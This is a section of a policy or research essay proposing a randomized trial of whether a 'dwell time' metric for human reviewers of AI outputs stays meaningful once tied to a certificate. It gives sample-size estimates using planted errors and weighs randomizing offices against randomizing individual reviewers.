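### Trying out a metric before anyone certifies it

A standards body could test whether a metric keeps its meaning before adding it to a standard. The trial would resemble the earlier proposal for scored reviewers, but with a certificate at stake for the whole office. To test dwell time, the standards body would recruit offices that use similar AI tools and openly log reviews, then tell reviewers and managers in a random half of them that dwell time counts toward a certificate worth having. An outside team would hide AI errors and correct copies in every office's work, including queues the certificate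 doesn't cover.

After six months, the team would compare how many hidden errors each group caught and how many correct outputs each wrongly changed. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50% takes as many planted errors as detecting the rise from 40% to 50% in the earlier proposal, about 385 per group if every result is independent. With the same correlation of 0.1 between one person's results, the total depends on how many planted errors each reviewer gets:

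| Planted errors per reviewer | Planted errors needed per group | Reviewers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 385 |
| 10 | About 730 | About 73 |
| 20 | About 1,120 | About 56 |
| 40 | About 1,890 | About 47 |

Giving each reviewer more planted errors soon stops helping. Even with an unlimited supply, the trial would need about 39 reviewers per group.

Randomizing individual reviewers within one office would be simpler, but it would leave out much of what a certificate changes. Managers can't easily install a timer for half of a team, and colleagues in different groups will talk to each other. Randomizing whole offices includes the managers' response but requires a larger trial. If each office has ten reviewers with 20 planted errors each, and results from the same office have an average correlation of 0.05, each group needs about 21 offices.

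The average catch rate also can't show whether dwell time still distinguishes careful reviewers from careless ones. To find out, the team has to compare the correlation between dwell time and catch rate in the two groups. Detecting a drop in this correlation from 0.5 to 0.2 would take about 134 reviewers per group. Twenty-one offices of ten reviewers each would provide enough if the offices didn't differ much.

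One of the two results could be good and the other bad. The certificate might make reviewers more vigilant, as inspections seem to have done in hospitals, and raise the catch rate from 60% to 65%. At the same time, every office might install a timer, so that dwell time no longer indicates who is careful. The standards body would then have a reason to keep the certificate but stop using dwell time to award it.

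A trial like this would be expensive, but a standards body could run it once so that each company doesn't have to run its own. Langer and colleagues caution that findings about oversight may not transfer between contexts, so a result from hiring wouldn't settle the question for radiology. A six-month hiring trial that began in early 2027 could produce results before the high-risk duties apply that December.
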